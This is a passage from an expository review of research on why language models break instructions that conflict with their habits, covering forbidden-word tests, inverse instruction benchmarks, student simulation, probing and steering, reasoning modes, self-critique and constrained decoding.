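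Agents' results also varied between attempts at the same task. They succeeded in 49.2% of all attempts, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 32.9% of tasks. The second figure would matter more to someone who delegates the same task every week.

Where the instructions appeared seems to have mattered little. Yang and colleagues put them in the system prompt for the simplest harness and in the first user message for the other four, and the same three kinds of instruction had the highest violation rates in both cases. This comparison is rough because the harnesses also differ in other ways. Besides their length, these tasks are difficult because the added instructions require agents to depart from their usual behavior, and a model may fail to do that even when it has only one step to take.

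## Instructions that go against a model's habits

A model's habits are what it writes without instructions to do otherwise. If it would begin nine out of ten shutoff notices with "Unfortunately", the manager's ban on that word goes against a strong habit. A ban on "serendipity" would be easy to follow because the model wouldn't use that word in a shutoff notice anyway. Several researchers argue that a model is more likely to break a constraint when the habit against it is stronger, even if the constraint is short, clear and the only one in the prompt.

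A model can understand a constraint and still fall back on a familiar solution that violates it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changed a condition in well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one puzzle about breeding rabbits, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence anyway.

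A judge read the start of each model's reasoning and decided whether the model had grasped the changed condition, to separate misunderstandings from later errors. On 34 altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B grasped the condition in 82% of attempts but answered only 49% of those correctly. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, grasped it in 76% of attempts and answered 59% of those correctly. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models, and some of the wrong answers will be ordinary mistakes in hard mathematics. But accuracy dropped sharply once more than about 40% of the reasoning resembled the solution to the original problem, so the familiar method probably caused many of the wrong answers.

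### Forbidding the obvious word

The most direct test of the claim measures how strong the habit is before adding the constraint. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___", that each had one obvious single-word answer. Each prompt was given with and without an instruction not to use that word.

Rana calls the strength of the habit semantic pressure. It is the probability that the obvious word is the first word of the answer when nothing forbids it:

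P₀ = Σᵥ P(*t*(*v*) | prompt) × P(end | prompt, *t*(*v*))

The sum is over the ways *v* of writing the word, such as with or without a capital letter, and *t*(*v*) is the token sequence for *v*. "End" means that the word stops there, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris".

Rana then collected 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place, 40,000 in all, and fitted a logistic curve to the violations:

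P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

With no pressure (P₀ = 0), the predicted rate is 1 / (1 + e^2.95), or 5.0%. With the maximum pressure (P₀ = 1), it is 1 / (1 + e^0.19), or 45.3%. The observed rates were close to these, at 5.4% for prompts with P₀ below 0.2 and 43.9% for those at 0.8 or above.

So the claim holds on average for this model. But even at the highest pressure, the model obeyed the ban more than half the time, though it would otherwise have used the banned word almost every time. The pressure curve also fits the averages of five groups of prompts well (R² = 0.93), but pressure accounts for little of the variation between individual answers (pseudo-R² = 0.165).

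The test is also unusually harsh, because the model had to give one word and the ban removed the only good one. Obeying meant saying something false or odd. With most bans, the model can still give a good answer without the forbidden word. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two small models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using five closely related ones. When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, the models followed the rules on only 25% to 34% of cards. When it listed them, Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 91% of cards, and gpt-oss-20b did so on 72% without reasoning and 97% with it. These models had a strong habit of using the forbidden words but usually overcame it when the prompt listed them. The manager's ban on "unfortunately" is much more like Taboo than the question about France.

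### Where the ban takes effect

Rana next asked what differs inside the model when the ban fails. The ban's suppression of the forbidden word is P₀ − P₁, where P₁ is the word's probability with the ban in place. Among prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the average suppression was 0.90 when the model's most likely answer avoided the word and 0.19 when it did not. Rana acknowledges that part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a failure is a case where the word remained likely.

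The model processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana converted the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities, using the step the model normally applies after the last layer. The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until about layer 22. Without the ban, it then rose in the same way whether or not the model would obey the ban on that prompt. With the ban, it peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when the model failed.

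Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. In the last layer, the feed-forward network added 12.4 to the forbidden word's score in high-pressure failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Failures and successes therefore differed more in how much the feed-forward network raised the word's score than in how much attention lowered it.

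Rana used activation patching to test for cause and effect. While the model processed a prompt with the ban, Rana replaced its internal state at one layer, at the point where the answer begins, with the state from the same prompt without the ban. Replacing the state at any layer up to 17 changed almost nothing. At later layers, the replacement raised the forbidden word's probability when the model had obeyed the ban. The increase was at most 0.07 up to layer 25, then 0.24 and 0.38 at the last two layers. When the model had broken the ban, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15.

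The figure of 0.38 is less impressive than it looks, since copying the last layer's state also copies the answer. The test does show that the ban takes effect late. Even after a replacement at layer 25, the last two layers could still apply most of the ban, presumably by using the instruction elsewhere in the text. The drop in failures doesn't describe a typical failure, because Rana patched equal numbers of prompts from five ranges of pressure. The highest range therefore supplied about a fifth of the patched failures but 70% of all failures.

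### Does naming the word backfire?

Banning a word by name can make a model more likely to use it, much as people told not to think of an elephant tend to think of one. For 62 of the 1,004 prompts with the lowest pressure, the forbidden word became the model's most likely answer only after the ban named it.

The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in only 27% of all failures, and also in 13% of successes. It lowered the probability noticeably but not enough in another 40% of failures, and made little difference in the remaining 33%. The model's attention isn't evidence that naming the word causes failures either, because the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

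These figures don't fully settle the question, because naming a word could raise its probability while the prohibition lowers it, and Rana measured only the net change. A better test would compare "Do not say Paris" with a ban that doesn't name the word, such as "Do not mention any cities". Rana leaves that test for future work.

The first version of the study, from January 2026, did not check how often its supposed signs of failure also appeared in successes, and its code had several errors. Figures quoted from that version are therefore unreliable. Rana reran every experiment for the current version.

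Results from one small model show that violations can rise with habit strength, and that a model can fail even when the ban is partly working. The 45% failure rate and the layers where the failures arise may not be the same in a larger model. Vasileva's 15 models, most of them much larger, obeyed a ban on one word 98% of the time when it was the only constraint, although the banned word was not the only good answer to a question.

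### Typos, wrong answers and other odd requests

Models also have habits of layout, correctness and style. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists what instruction-tuning data usually reward, such as tidy formatting and correct answers, and tests models with instructions that ask for the opposite. The benchmark has 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, and judge models grade the answers. The table shows English scores for some of the models, all from 2025. Claude 4 Opus ran in thinking mode.

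| Type of instruction | Example | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | Qwen3 235B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty question | A sum with four wrong options | 56.7 | 29.6 | 65.9 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Deliberate flaws | One typo in the first sentence, two in the second, three in the third | 88.4 | 83.7 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | A database command with no comments | 82.9 | 80.1 | 85.0 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
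| Unusual layout | Ten tips with no list or paragraph breaks | 68.4 | 47.5 | 71.7 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Ten easy questions, only five to get right | 78.9 | 90.3 | 32.6 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Familiar problem, new question | Two runners finish a 400-metre path at different speeds; how far did each run? | 70.6 | 61.9 | 63.2 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Instructions changed midway | Several questions withdrawn before the real one | 84.6 | 61.1 | 77.8 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
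| Answer from a false text | A passage that credits H.G. Wells with *The Hound of the Baskervilles* | 82.1 | 85.2 | 75.9 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| Overall | | 75.7 | 67.2 | 64.6 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

The best English score was o3's 75.7%, while many models, including some tiny ones, already scored above 80% on IFEval. The rankings also differed. Among 15 models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top two places on both benchmarks, but GPT-OSS 120B fell from fourth on IFEval to ninth. Qwen3 235B Instruct fell from fifth to 13th according to the paper's chart, or 15th according to its text. Claude 4 Opus rose from fifth to third with thinking on and fell from seventh to tenth with it off.

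Zhang and colleagues blame "cognitive inertia", a tendency to repeat patterns learned in instruction tuning. That is plausible, but they did not examine the models' training data or measure how strong each habit was. Something besides habit, perhaps practice, also seems to affect the scores. Models often comment their code, yet all five in the table left comments out at least about 80% of the time when told to. Users often ask for bare code, so the models have probably had practice at it. Hardly anyone asks for exactly five wrong answers out of ten, and GPT-OSS 120B followed that type of instruction only a third of the time.

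The faulty questions instead test whether a model points out a mistake without being asked. In one, Claude 4 Opus worked out that an empty cup weighs 75 grams, saw that this was not among the options, and chose 45 grams. It should have pointed out the mistake, but it broke no stated instruction.

Most of the models could produce an acceptable answer occasionally. When Zhang and colleagues took the best of 32 attempts, four of the five models scored around 90% or higher. This measure is generous, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 90% of the time. The result still suggests that further training could make acceptable answers more common.

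### Playing a weaker student

Developers train models to be correct, so being wrong on purpose goes against one of a model's strongest habits. Teachers and designers of educational software would like models to do it so that they can practise on simulated students who make realistic mistakes.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) asked models to answer questions about a text as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and reminded them that such a student may not always be right. Real pupils got 68.7% of the questions right, while the strongest models, including GPT-5.4, approached 98%. The wording of the prompt partly explains this gap. If most pupils get most questions right, then the typical answer to most questions is the correct one. A model that always gives the typical answer will therefore score far higher than a typical pupil, even though it has followed the instruction on each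 question.

This reading is less plausible when a model is asked for students' actual mistakes. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), one model solved 92.4% of the maths questions but reproduced students' wrong answers only 66.3% of the time. For another model, the figures were 74.1% and 40.6%. Habit may not explain the whole gap, since the task also requires knowing how students go wrong. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) found that models told to play a strong maths student scored about the same as usual, while their results as a weak student varied widely. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters did not help.

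Some models can start playing a student with a misconception but can't stay in the role. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), the stronger models often explained a student's misconception coherently. Once they received feedback, they dropped the misconception and solved the problem correctly, whether or not the feedback addressed the mistake, which made them much easier to teach than a real student.

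*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox. A model can't unlearn expert methods on request, so they continue to shape its answers when it plays a novice. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, had more success with a precise request, a list of the maths skills that the student has and lacks. Models could suppress some skills and keep others, though how well depended on the model. One of their measures averages a model's accuracy on the skills it should keep with its error rate on those it should lose:

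*C* = (1/*K*) Σᵢ [*k*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + (1 − *k*ᵢ)(1 − *a*ᵢ)]

Here *K* is the number of skills, *a*ᵢ is the accuracy on skill *i*, and *k*ᵢ is 1 if the student has the skill and 0 if not. The score is easy to misread, because a model that ignores the list and gets everything right still scores 0.75 for a student who lacks one of four skills.

Changing the task may work better than insisting on one that goes against a model's habits. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) has a model predict what a student will answer instead of playing the student, so the model can use what it knows rather than having to hold it back. The resulting spread of scores was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to that of real students than the spread from the best competing method.

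### Does the model represent the instruction it breaks?

Kruthof's models could restate constraints that their proposals had broken, but they might have been copying them from the conversation. Researchers can look for more direct evidence that a model represents a constraint by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* tested short instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym" on OLMo-2 models with one billion and seven billion parameters. The models had formed a compact representation of the instruction, called an instruction vector, by the full stop that ended it, before they processed the adjective. When *Patches of Nonlinearity* copied these activations into a prompt with no instruction, the correct answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next words. This is better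 evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model uses the representation.

The probe was over 98% accurate at identifying the task an instruction described, even in pretrained models without instruction tuning. Tuning connected this representation to the later layers, where different instructions activate different parts. So a model can represent an instruction without being able to carry it out. But the instructions tested were simple, and none included a constraint that went against a model's habits.

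Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, used probes of a model's internal states to predict whether it would comply. The probes worked fairly well on new tasks, scoring about 0.7 to 0.9 where 0.5 is chance, but were close to chance on new types of instruction. Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, also found that internal states help somewhat in predicting failure but are inadequate in complex cases.

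Such a probe may only recognise the prompt. If a model usually fails at word counts, a probe that detects a word-count instruction will predict failure without detecting anything about how the model handles it. The poor results on new types of instruction fit this explanation. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues also found that their signal had more to do with how a prompt was phrased than with how difficult it was, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation than phrasing.

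Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models a system prompt and a user message with incompatible constraints, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts, though it nearly always met the same constraints when they didn't conflict. A classifier given only a description of the prompt (which constraints it contained, how each was worded and which message contained it) predicted with 80% accuracy which constraint a model would follow. A probe on the activations reached 97%.

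The 17-point difference suggests that the probe detects more than the type of prompt, but it probably overstates how much more. The simpler classifier added up the effects of each feature separately, so it couldn't learn that a model might prefer prose to JSON regardless of which message contained the request for prose. Its inputs also didn't include which of 50 tasks the user had set. The probe, meanwhile, read the activations just before the first word of the answer. When the conflict is between starting with "Hello" and starting with "Greetings", those activations should reveal the choice, because the model is about to make it. Predicting that choice doesn't show that the model registers that it is breaking an instruction.

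Researchers who can read the outcome from a model's activations can't always change it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. A pattern averaged from four probes raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four conflicts, but the pattern that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2025), Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues took the difference between a model's activations with and without an instruction, and found that adding it made the model more likely to comply.

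Steering may be most useful where a plain instruction fails, because it can be less effective than an instruction that works. In the Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues steered Gemma away from the forbidden concepts without listing the words, and it followed the rules on about 56% of cards, compared with 91% when the prompt listed the words.

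## Whether thinking and checking before answering helps

A model that drafts the tenant notice before sending it has a chance to remove habitual wording, such as an opening "Unfortunately", before the manager sees it. Thinking mode allows this because the model writes out its reasoning before its final answer. There it can also list the constraints, work out that 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. is five hours, and plan how many sentences fit into 150 words.

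The opposing claim is that reasoning leads a model away from the constraints. If the model writes a thousand words about plumbing and worried tenants before it writes the notice, the instruction is further back in the text and the model has more material than the word limit allows. The results so far don't settle whether reasoning helps. Thinking brought large gains in ComplexIF and a small one for GPT-5 in AdvancedIF, while asking for a plan made no difference in CSE.

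### Lower scores with reasoning

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) and compared the results with direct answers. Of the 14 models in their results, 13 met fewer of IFEval's constraints when they reasoned first, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B had the largest drop on IFEval, from 75.2% to 59.0%.

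On IFEval, scores fell by an average of 5.6 points across 13 of the models, but some strong models hardly changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2% to 84.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 90.2% in its own thinking mode. The biggest drops came from models that were prompted to reason but had little special training for it, so those drops are weak evidence about the thinking modes people use now.

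To see what went wrong, Li and colleagues read all 541 IFEval cases and over 1,000 from ComplexBench. Reasoning tended to help with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual rules about words and letters, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and neglected a simple rule such as a word limit, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. Similarly, a model might break a rule against naming the plumber so that tenants know who is at the door.

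In one of the successes, the user asked the model to repeat the request before suggesting a name for a fashion company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the repetition when it answered directly and included it when it reasoned first. However, a model's answer can still differ from what it decided while reasoning. In this case, the model chose "Cipher" in its reasoning but proposed "Thread" in its answer.

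Li and colleagues tried four remedies:

- Adding worked examples to the prompt gave mixed results and badly hurt some models. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval.
- Having the model review its reasoning and answer, then revise if necessary, helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval but hurt ten of 14 on ComplexBench.
- Letting the model decide whether to reason helped ten models on IFEval and all of them on ComplexBench, though models often chose to reason when they didn't need to.
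- Training a separate classifier for each model, to predict when reasoning would help, improved nearly every score.

They recommend the classifier as the best overall, but they compare it with reasoning on every prompt. On IFEval, ten of 13 models scored lower with the classifier than with no reasoning, though this comparison is rough because half of the prompts were used to train the classifier. Reviewing the finished answer beat no reasoning for seven of the 13, including Qwen2.5 7B, which rose from 63.6% to 74.3%.

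### Long reasoning on hard problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 open reasoning models on MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems with one to three checkable constraints each. The best model, Qwen3 14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of prompts, and the larger Qwen3 32B did so on 43.8%.

The longer a model reasoned, the less often it met the constraints. But hard problems need more reasoning, and the models also met fewer constraints on them, so this correlation doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the failures. A better test made one small model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. On grade-school problems, the share of constraints it met fell steadily as the number of added "Waits" rose from two to eight.

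Fu and colleagues also trained the same small model with different output limits. As the limit rose from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the share of MathIF prompts it passed fell from 19.1% to 14.3%, while its score on other maths tests rose from 28.7% to 39.8%. The MathIF difference is about 20 prompts, which is weak evidence. Li and colleagues, using different models and easier tasks, found no meaningful relation between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed instructions.

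### Rules for the reasoning itself

Some users set rules for the reasoning as well as the answer. A company that pays by the token might want short reasoning, and an auditor might want reasoning in a language they can read. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 300 questions, each with one such rule. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words, it began by discussing the request, which already broke the limit.

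On average, the models followed rules about their hidden reasoning in 15.6% of cases, compared with 57.3% when the same rules applied to reasoning written out in the visible answer. No model ever wrote its hidden reasoning in JSON or in capitals, though GPT-OSS 120B produced JSON in 75% of its visible answers. The models therefore failed to use at least some skills they had. Kwon and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, because it rewards correct final answers and puts little weight on how the reasoning looks.

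Telling a model that its reasoning had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by about 17 points, but no model reached 45%. Part of the gain was on word limits, which models may have met only because they had less left to think about on the second try. Training on a few hundred corrected examples raised GPT-OSS 20B's compliance from 11% to 27%. More of the same training raised it to 44%, but the model's accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 68%.

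This doesn't directly matter to the manager, since a model can write a tidy notice even if its reasoning is untidy. But it shows that a model's reasoning is harder to control with instructions than its answers.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Reasoning models and ordinary ones differ in training as well as in thinking, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this problem by running the same models on IFEval with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the pass rates of five Qwen3 models fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points, while those of four Hunyuan models, from another developer, rose by zero to 3.3 points.

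The average changes were small, but many individual results changed. Between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail in Qwen3, and 19% to 24% did in Hunyuan. For Qwen3 14B, thinking turned 4.8% of prompts from fail to pass and 5.4% from pass to fail. Some of these switches may mean little, since even a trivial change to a prompt can flip a borderline result. But the changes followed a pattern across types of constraint, shown here as the change in percentage points when thinking is on.

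| Kind of constraint | Examples | Qwen3, pooled | Hunyuan, range over four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Number of words, how often a letter appears, the first word of a given paragraph | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Exact form | No commas, all capitals, a fixed closing phrase | −8.5 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
| No stable effect | Forbidden words, number of sentences, JSON | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Planning constraints require a model to keep track of something over the whole answer, and reasoning gives it a place to do so. An exact-form constraint is easy to understand, but one stray comma breaks it. The Qwen3 column is partly circular because Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints by how those models had responded. The Hunyuan results are a stronger test because the groups were already fixed, and all four models showed the same split.

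Answer length explains much of the loss on exact form, since a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to around two. This comparison probably overstates the role of length. One constraint requires the model to repeat the prompt, and an answer that omits it is shorter as a result, so matching by length excludes some of the failures. The typical answer also barely changed in length, and a minority of much longer answers raised the average.

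The content of the reasoning poorly predicted success. A program scored how relevant each piece of reasoning was to its constraint, and for planning constraints this score had almost no correlation with passing (about 0.02). Average relevance was highest in the 39 cases where thinking had turned a pass into a failure.

Senthil Kumar also copied activations, one component at a time, from the mode that had passed into the mode that had failed. These activations came only from reading the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. For 52% of the exact-form failures and 31% of the planning failures, at least one copy repaired the failure. So some exact-form failures seem to depend on how the model processes the prompt in thinking mode, and long reasoning can't be their only cause. The gains on planning depend more on the reasoning itself.

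### Why the studies disagree

A benchmark's mix of constraints can affect whether thinking appears to help. Given the average effects above, thinking would lower Qwen3's score by about 1.6 points and raise Hunyuan's by about 3.9 on a test that was half planning and half exact form. ComplexIF borrows constraints from IFBench, many of which involve counting or coordinating parts of an answer, and this may be why thinking helped so much there. MathIF uses many exact-form rules, such as a ban on commas or a fixed last line, and reasoning models score poorly on it.

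The mix can't explain every disagreement. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, found that step-by-step prompting raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's constraint-level rate on IFEval from 79.5% to 83.6%. Li and colleagues found a slight drop for the same model and benchmark. The two studies' starting scores differ by 11 points, more than either effect, so differences in prompts and scoring could easily have produced the opposite results.

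For the manager's notice, thinking before answering is most likely to help with the word limit, because meeting it takes planning. The model should be about as likely to avoid "unfortunately" with or without thinking first.

### When constraints spoil the answer

Constraints can also interfere with reasoning, making a model worse at the task. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* tested 21 models on maths, questions that need several facts, and programming. Each model retried problems it had already solved, with constraints drawn from its own answers.

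Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the problems on average, GPT-4.1 mini 76.3% and GLM-Z1-32B 64.9%. Performance fell most in programming, where GPT-4.1 mini solved only about half of the problems again, though it met 90.9% of constraints on IFEval.

Some of this loss is not caused by constraints. If researchers select the problems a model got right, they include a few lucky successes, some of which the model will miss next time. When the study only rephrased the maths problems at greater length, six models solved 92.6% to 97.9% of them again, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% with constraints. For Qwen2.5 7B, more than half of the loss occurred even without constraints. The study did not report this check for the other two subjects, where the losses were larger.

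Its examination of failures also found that models sometimes reasoned their way to a wrong answer, and sometimes had the right solution but left out a unit, missed a special case or used the wrong format. The automatic grader rejected answers with a missing unit, which a user might have accepted. Telling models to think first and then write an answer that met the constraints didn't help. Five of the six models changed little, and GLM-Z1-32B got much worse.

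### Does the model lose sight of the constraint?

A popular explanation for broken constraints is that the model stops attending to them. At each step, the attention weights on the text so far add up to 1. Li and colleagues averaged the weights on the constraint's tokens over the network's attention heads and layers. If *C* is the set of constraint tokens and *a*ⱼ the weight on token *j*, their measure at each step is

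constraint attention = (1/|*C*|) Σ_{*j*∈*C*} *a*ⱼ

They then compared its average over the answer with and without reasoning. The average usually fell when the model reasoned, and in the small Qwen2.5 1.5B it fell more in cases where reasoning had made the result worse.

*On the Paradoxical Interference* seems to have found the opposite. For each attention head, it takes the smallest group of tokens that together receive half of the attention, and calculates

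score = (constraint tokens' share of that group) / (constraint tokens' share of the whole context)

A score of 2 means constraint tokens are twice as common among the most attended tokens as in the whole text. In the last four layers of seven models, the score was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end.

The findings are compatible because Li and colleagues counted broken constraints as failures, while the other study counted wrong answers to the problem. A model could break a constraint that has too little influence on its response, and a constraint with too much influence could lead it to a wrong answer.

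The measures also respond differently to length. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over 300 tokens, and then over 1,000 after adding some reasoning. The average weight on each constraint token falls from 0.33% to 0.1%, even though the model still gives the constraint tokens the same weight as all the others. The other score stays at 1. Reasoning would therefore lower the first measure anyway, so only the difference in that measure between good and bad outcomes is informative.

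Even that difference doesn't establish a cause. Attention weights show which tokens the network reads from, but not what it takes from them or how later layers use it. If the reasoning repeats "no more than 150 words", the model can read the limit there and pay less attention to the original without losing anything. The causation could also be reversed, with a model looking back at a constraint more often because it is having trouble. Rana's attention figures also hardly differed between obeyed and broken bans.

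An experiment by Fu and colleagues gives better evidence. They repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3 32B's task-level pass rate rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For two weaker models, the gains were smaller and the losses larger. So a reminder close to the answer can help a model follow the constraint, though it may also make the model solve fewer problems. The reminder might work by shortening the distance to the constraint or by emphasising it, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

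### Critique and revision

A system can check a finished answer and send it back for repair instead of relying on reasoning before the answer. Self-Refine, from 2023, has one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, with no extra training. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the misconception behind an error also affects the critique, the revision may only reword the error.

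Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, made the critique more specific. DeCRIM splits a prompt into separate constraints, has a critic check each one, and asks for a revision only if the critic finds one unmet, for up to ten rounds. They tested it with Mistral 7B on IFEval and on RealInstruct, a set of 302 requests from real users, and varied the splitter and the critic. The table shows task-level pass rates from each method's best round, which slightly inflates all the scores.

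| Method | Who lists the constraints | Who checks the answer | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | – | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Self-Refine | – | Mistral | 77.2 | 59.5 |
| DeCRIM | Mistral | Mistral | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| DeCRIM | Mistral | Mistral trained as a critic | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| DeCRIM | The benchmark | Mistral trained as a critic | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| DeCRIM | The benchmark | GPT-4 | – | 68.2 |
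| DeCRIM | The benchmark | The benchmark's own checker | 93.7 | 80.4 |

Mistral gained almost nothing from criticising its own answers because it rarely recognised a broken constraint. It improved a lot with an accurate critic, so it could often repair a fault once something else had found it. But about half of the IFEval failures remained even when the benchmark's own checker pointed out the faults, since a critic can't supply a skill that the model lacks. When another model compared IFEval answers before and after revision, it rated the original better more often than the revision.

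A critic's false alarms matter as much as the faults it misses. Let *P* be the share of answers that already pass. Suppose the critic flags a share *d* of the bad answers, and revision fixes a share *r* of those. Suppose it also flags a share *f* of the good answers, and revision spoils a share *h* of those. The pass rate then changes by

(1 − *P*)*dr* − *Pfh*

With *P* = 0.75, *d* = 0.4, *f* = 0.1 and *r* = *h* = 0.5, revision adds 5 points and removes 3.75. If the same critic checks a model that is right 95% of the time, revision adds 1 point and removes 4.75, so a more accurate model needs a more careful critic for revision to help.

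Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured how many answers five newer models corrected and how many they spoiled when revising without outside help. One task was to set each variable in a long logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula was true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, much like an answer to a prompt with many checkable constraints. Revision raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 60.7% to 82.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it spoiled no more than 2.1% of any model's answers. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, which are harder to check, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%.

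The results on these tasks are consistent with results on actual instruction-following benchmarks. Reviewing answers helped most of the models Li and colleagues tested on IFEval, which has simple rules, but hurt most of them on ComplexBench, which has complicated ones. In CSE, where a program could check every constraint, self-correction helped DeepSeek V4 Pro considerably but didn't help Claude Opus 4.7.

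### Finding conflicts before the final answer

Revising an answer to meet one constraint can break another. Zhao and colleagues try to find such conflicts before the model writes its final answer. Their method takes 11 trial answers to a prompt and estimates how meeting constraint *i* affects the chance of meeting constraint *j*:

*w*ᵢⱼ = (*S*ⱼ − *S*ⱼ|ᵢ) / *S*ⱼ

Here *S*ⱼ is the average score for constraint *j* over all trials, and *S*ⱼ|ᵢ is the average over the trials that met constraint *i*. A positive weight suggests that the two constraints conflict. The method treats the constraints as points in a graph, connects them by the links with the lowest total weight, and looks for the conflicts that remain. A model then writes an extra instruction for each conflict. If a text must be comprehensive but no longer than 200 words, the instruction might be to use short sections with bullet points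 for the key details.

GPT-4o's constraint-level rate on IFEval rose from 78.9% to 88.7% with this method, compared with 86.2% for DeCRIM and 84.5% when the model reviewed its own answer. Without the extra instructions, the method reached 84.5%. Its largest advantage over DeCRIM was on conflicting constraints, where it resolved 84.6% of conflicts on IFEval, compared with 68.4% for DeCRIM.

Eleven trials are very few for estimating these weights. Suppose six of the 11 meet constraint *j*, including two of the five that meet *i*. The weight is 0.27, which is below the method's conflict threshold of 0.3, so the two constraints are treated as unrelated. If one of those two trials had missed *j*, the weight would be 0.56, a clear conflict. Zhao and colleagues also report only about 25% extra computation on average, which looks too low for a method that writes 11 trial answers. It would be useful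 to compare the method with simply checking those 11 answers and sending the best one.

The method can help when constraints compete for space or call for different styles, but not when no answer could meet all of them. In that case, an extra instruction might even hide the contradiction from the user.

### Controlling the writing directly

Constrained decoding enforces a rule while the model writes. Before the system picks each token, a program gives a score of minus infinity to every token that would break the rule. The softmax function turns that score into a probability of zero, and the allowed tokens share what is left:

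p′(*v*) = p(*v*) / Σ_{allowed *u*} p(*u*)

Suppose a notice would start with "Unfortunately" 90% of the time, "Please" 6% and "We" 4%. If the program blocks "Unfortunately", the probabilities of the other two rise to 60% and 40%. The ban holds every time, however likely the blocked word was. Developers use the same technique to guarantee valid JSON, because a program can work out which symbols may come next.

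The guarantee covers only what the program checks. The model may write "Regrettably" instead, which obeys the ban but not the manager's wish for a calm tone. If the program blocks the contractor's name after "The work will be carried out by", the model has to finish a sentence it would otherwise have begun differently, and it might invent another company. In Rana's test, blocking "Paris" would have reduced violations to zero and made every answer about the capital of France wrong. The program can also stop the notice at 150 words, but it can't ensure that the model has offered bottled water by then.

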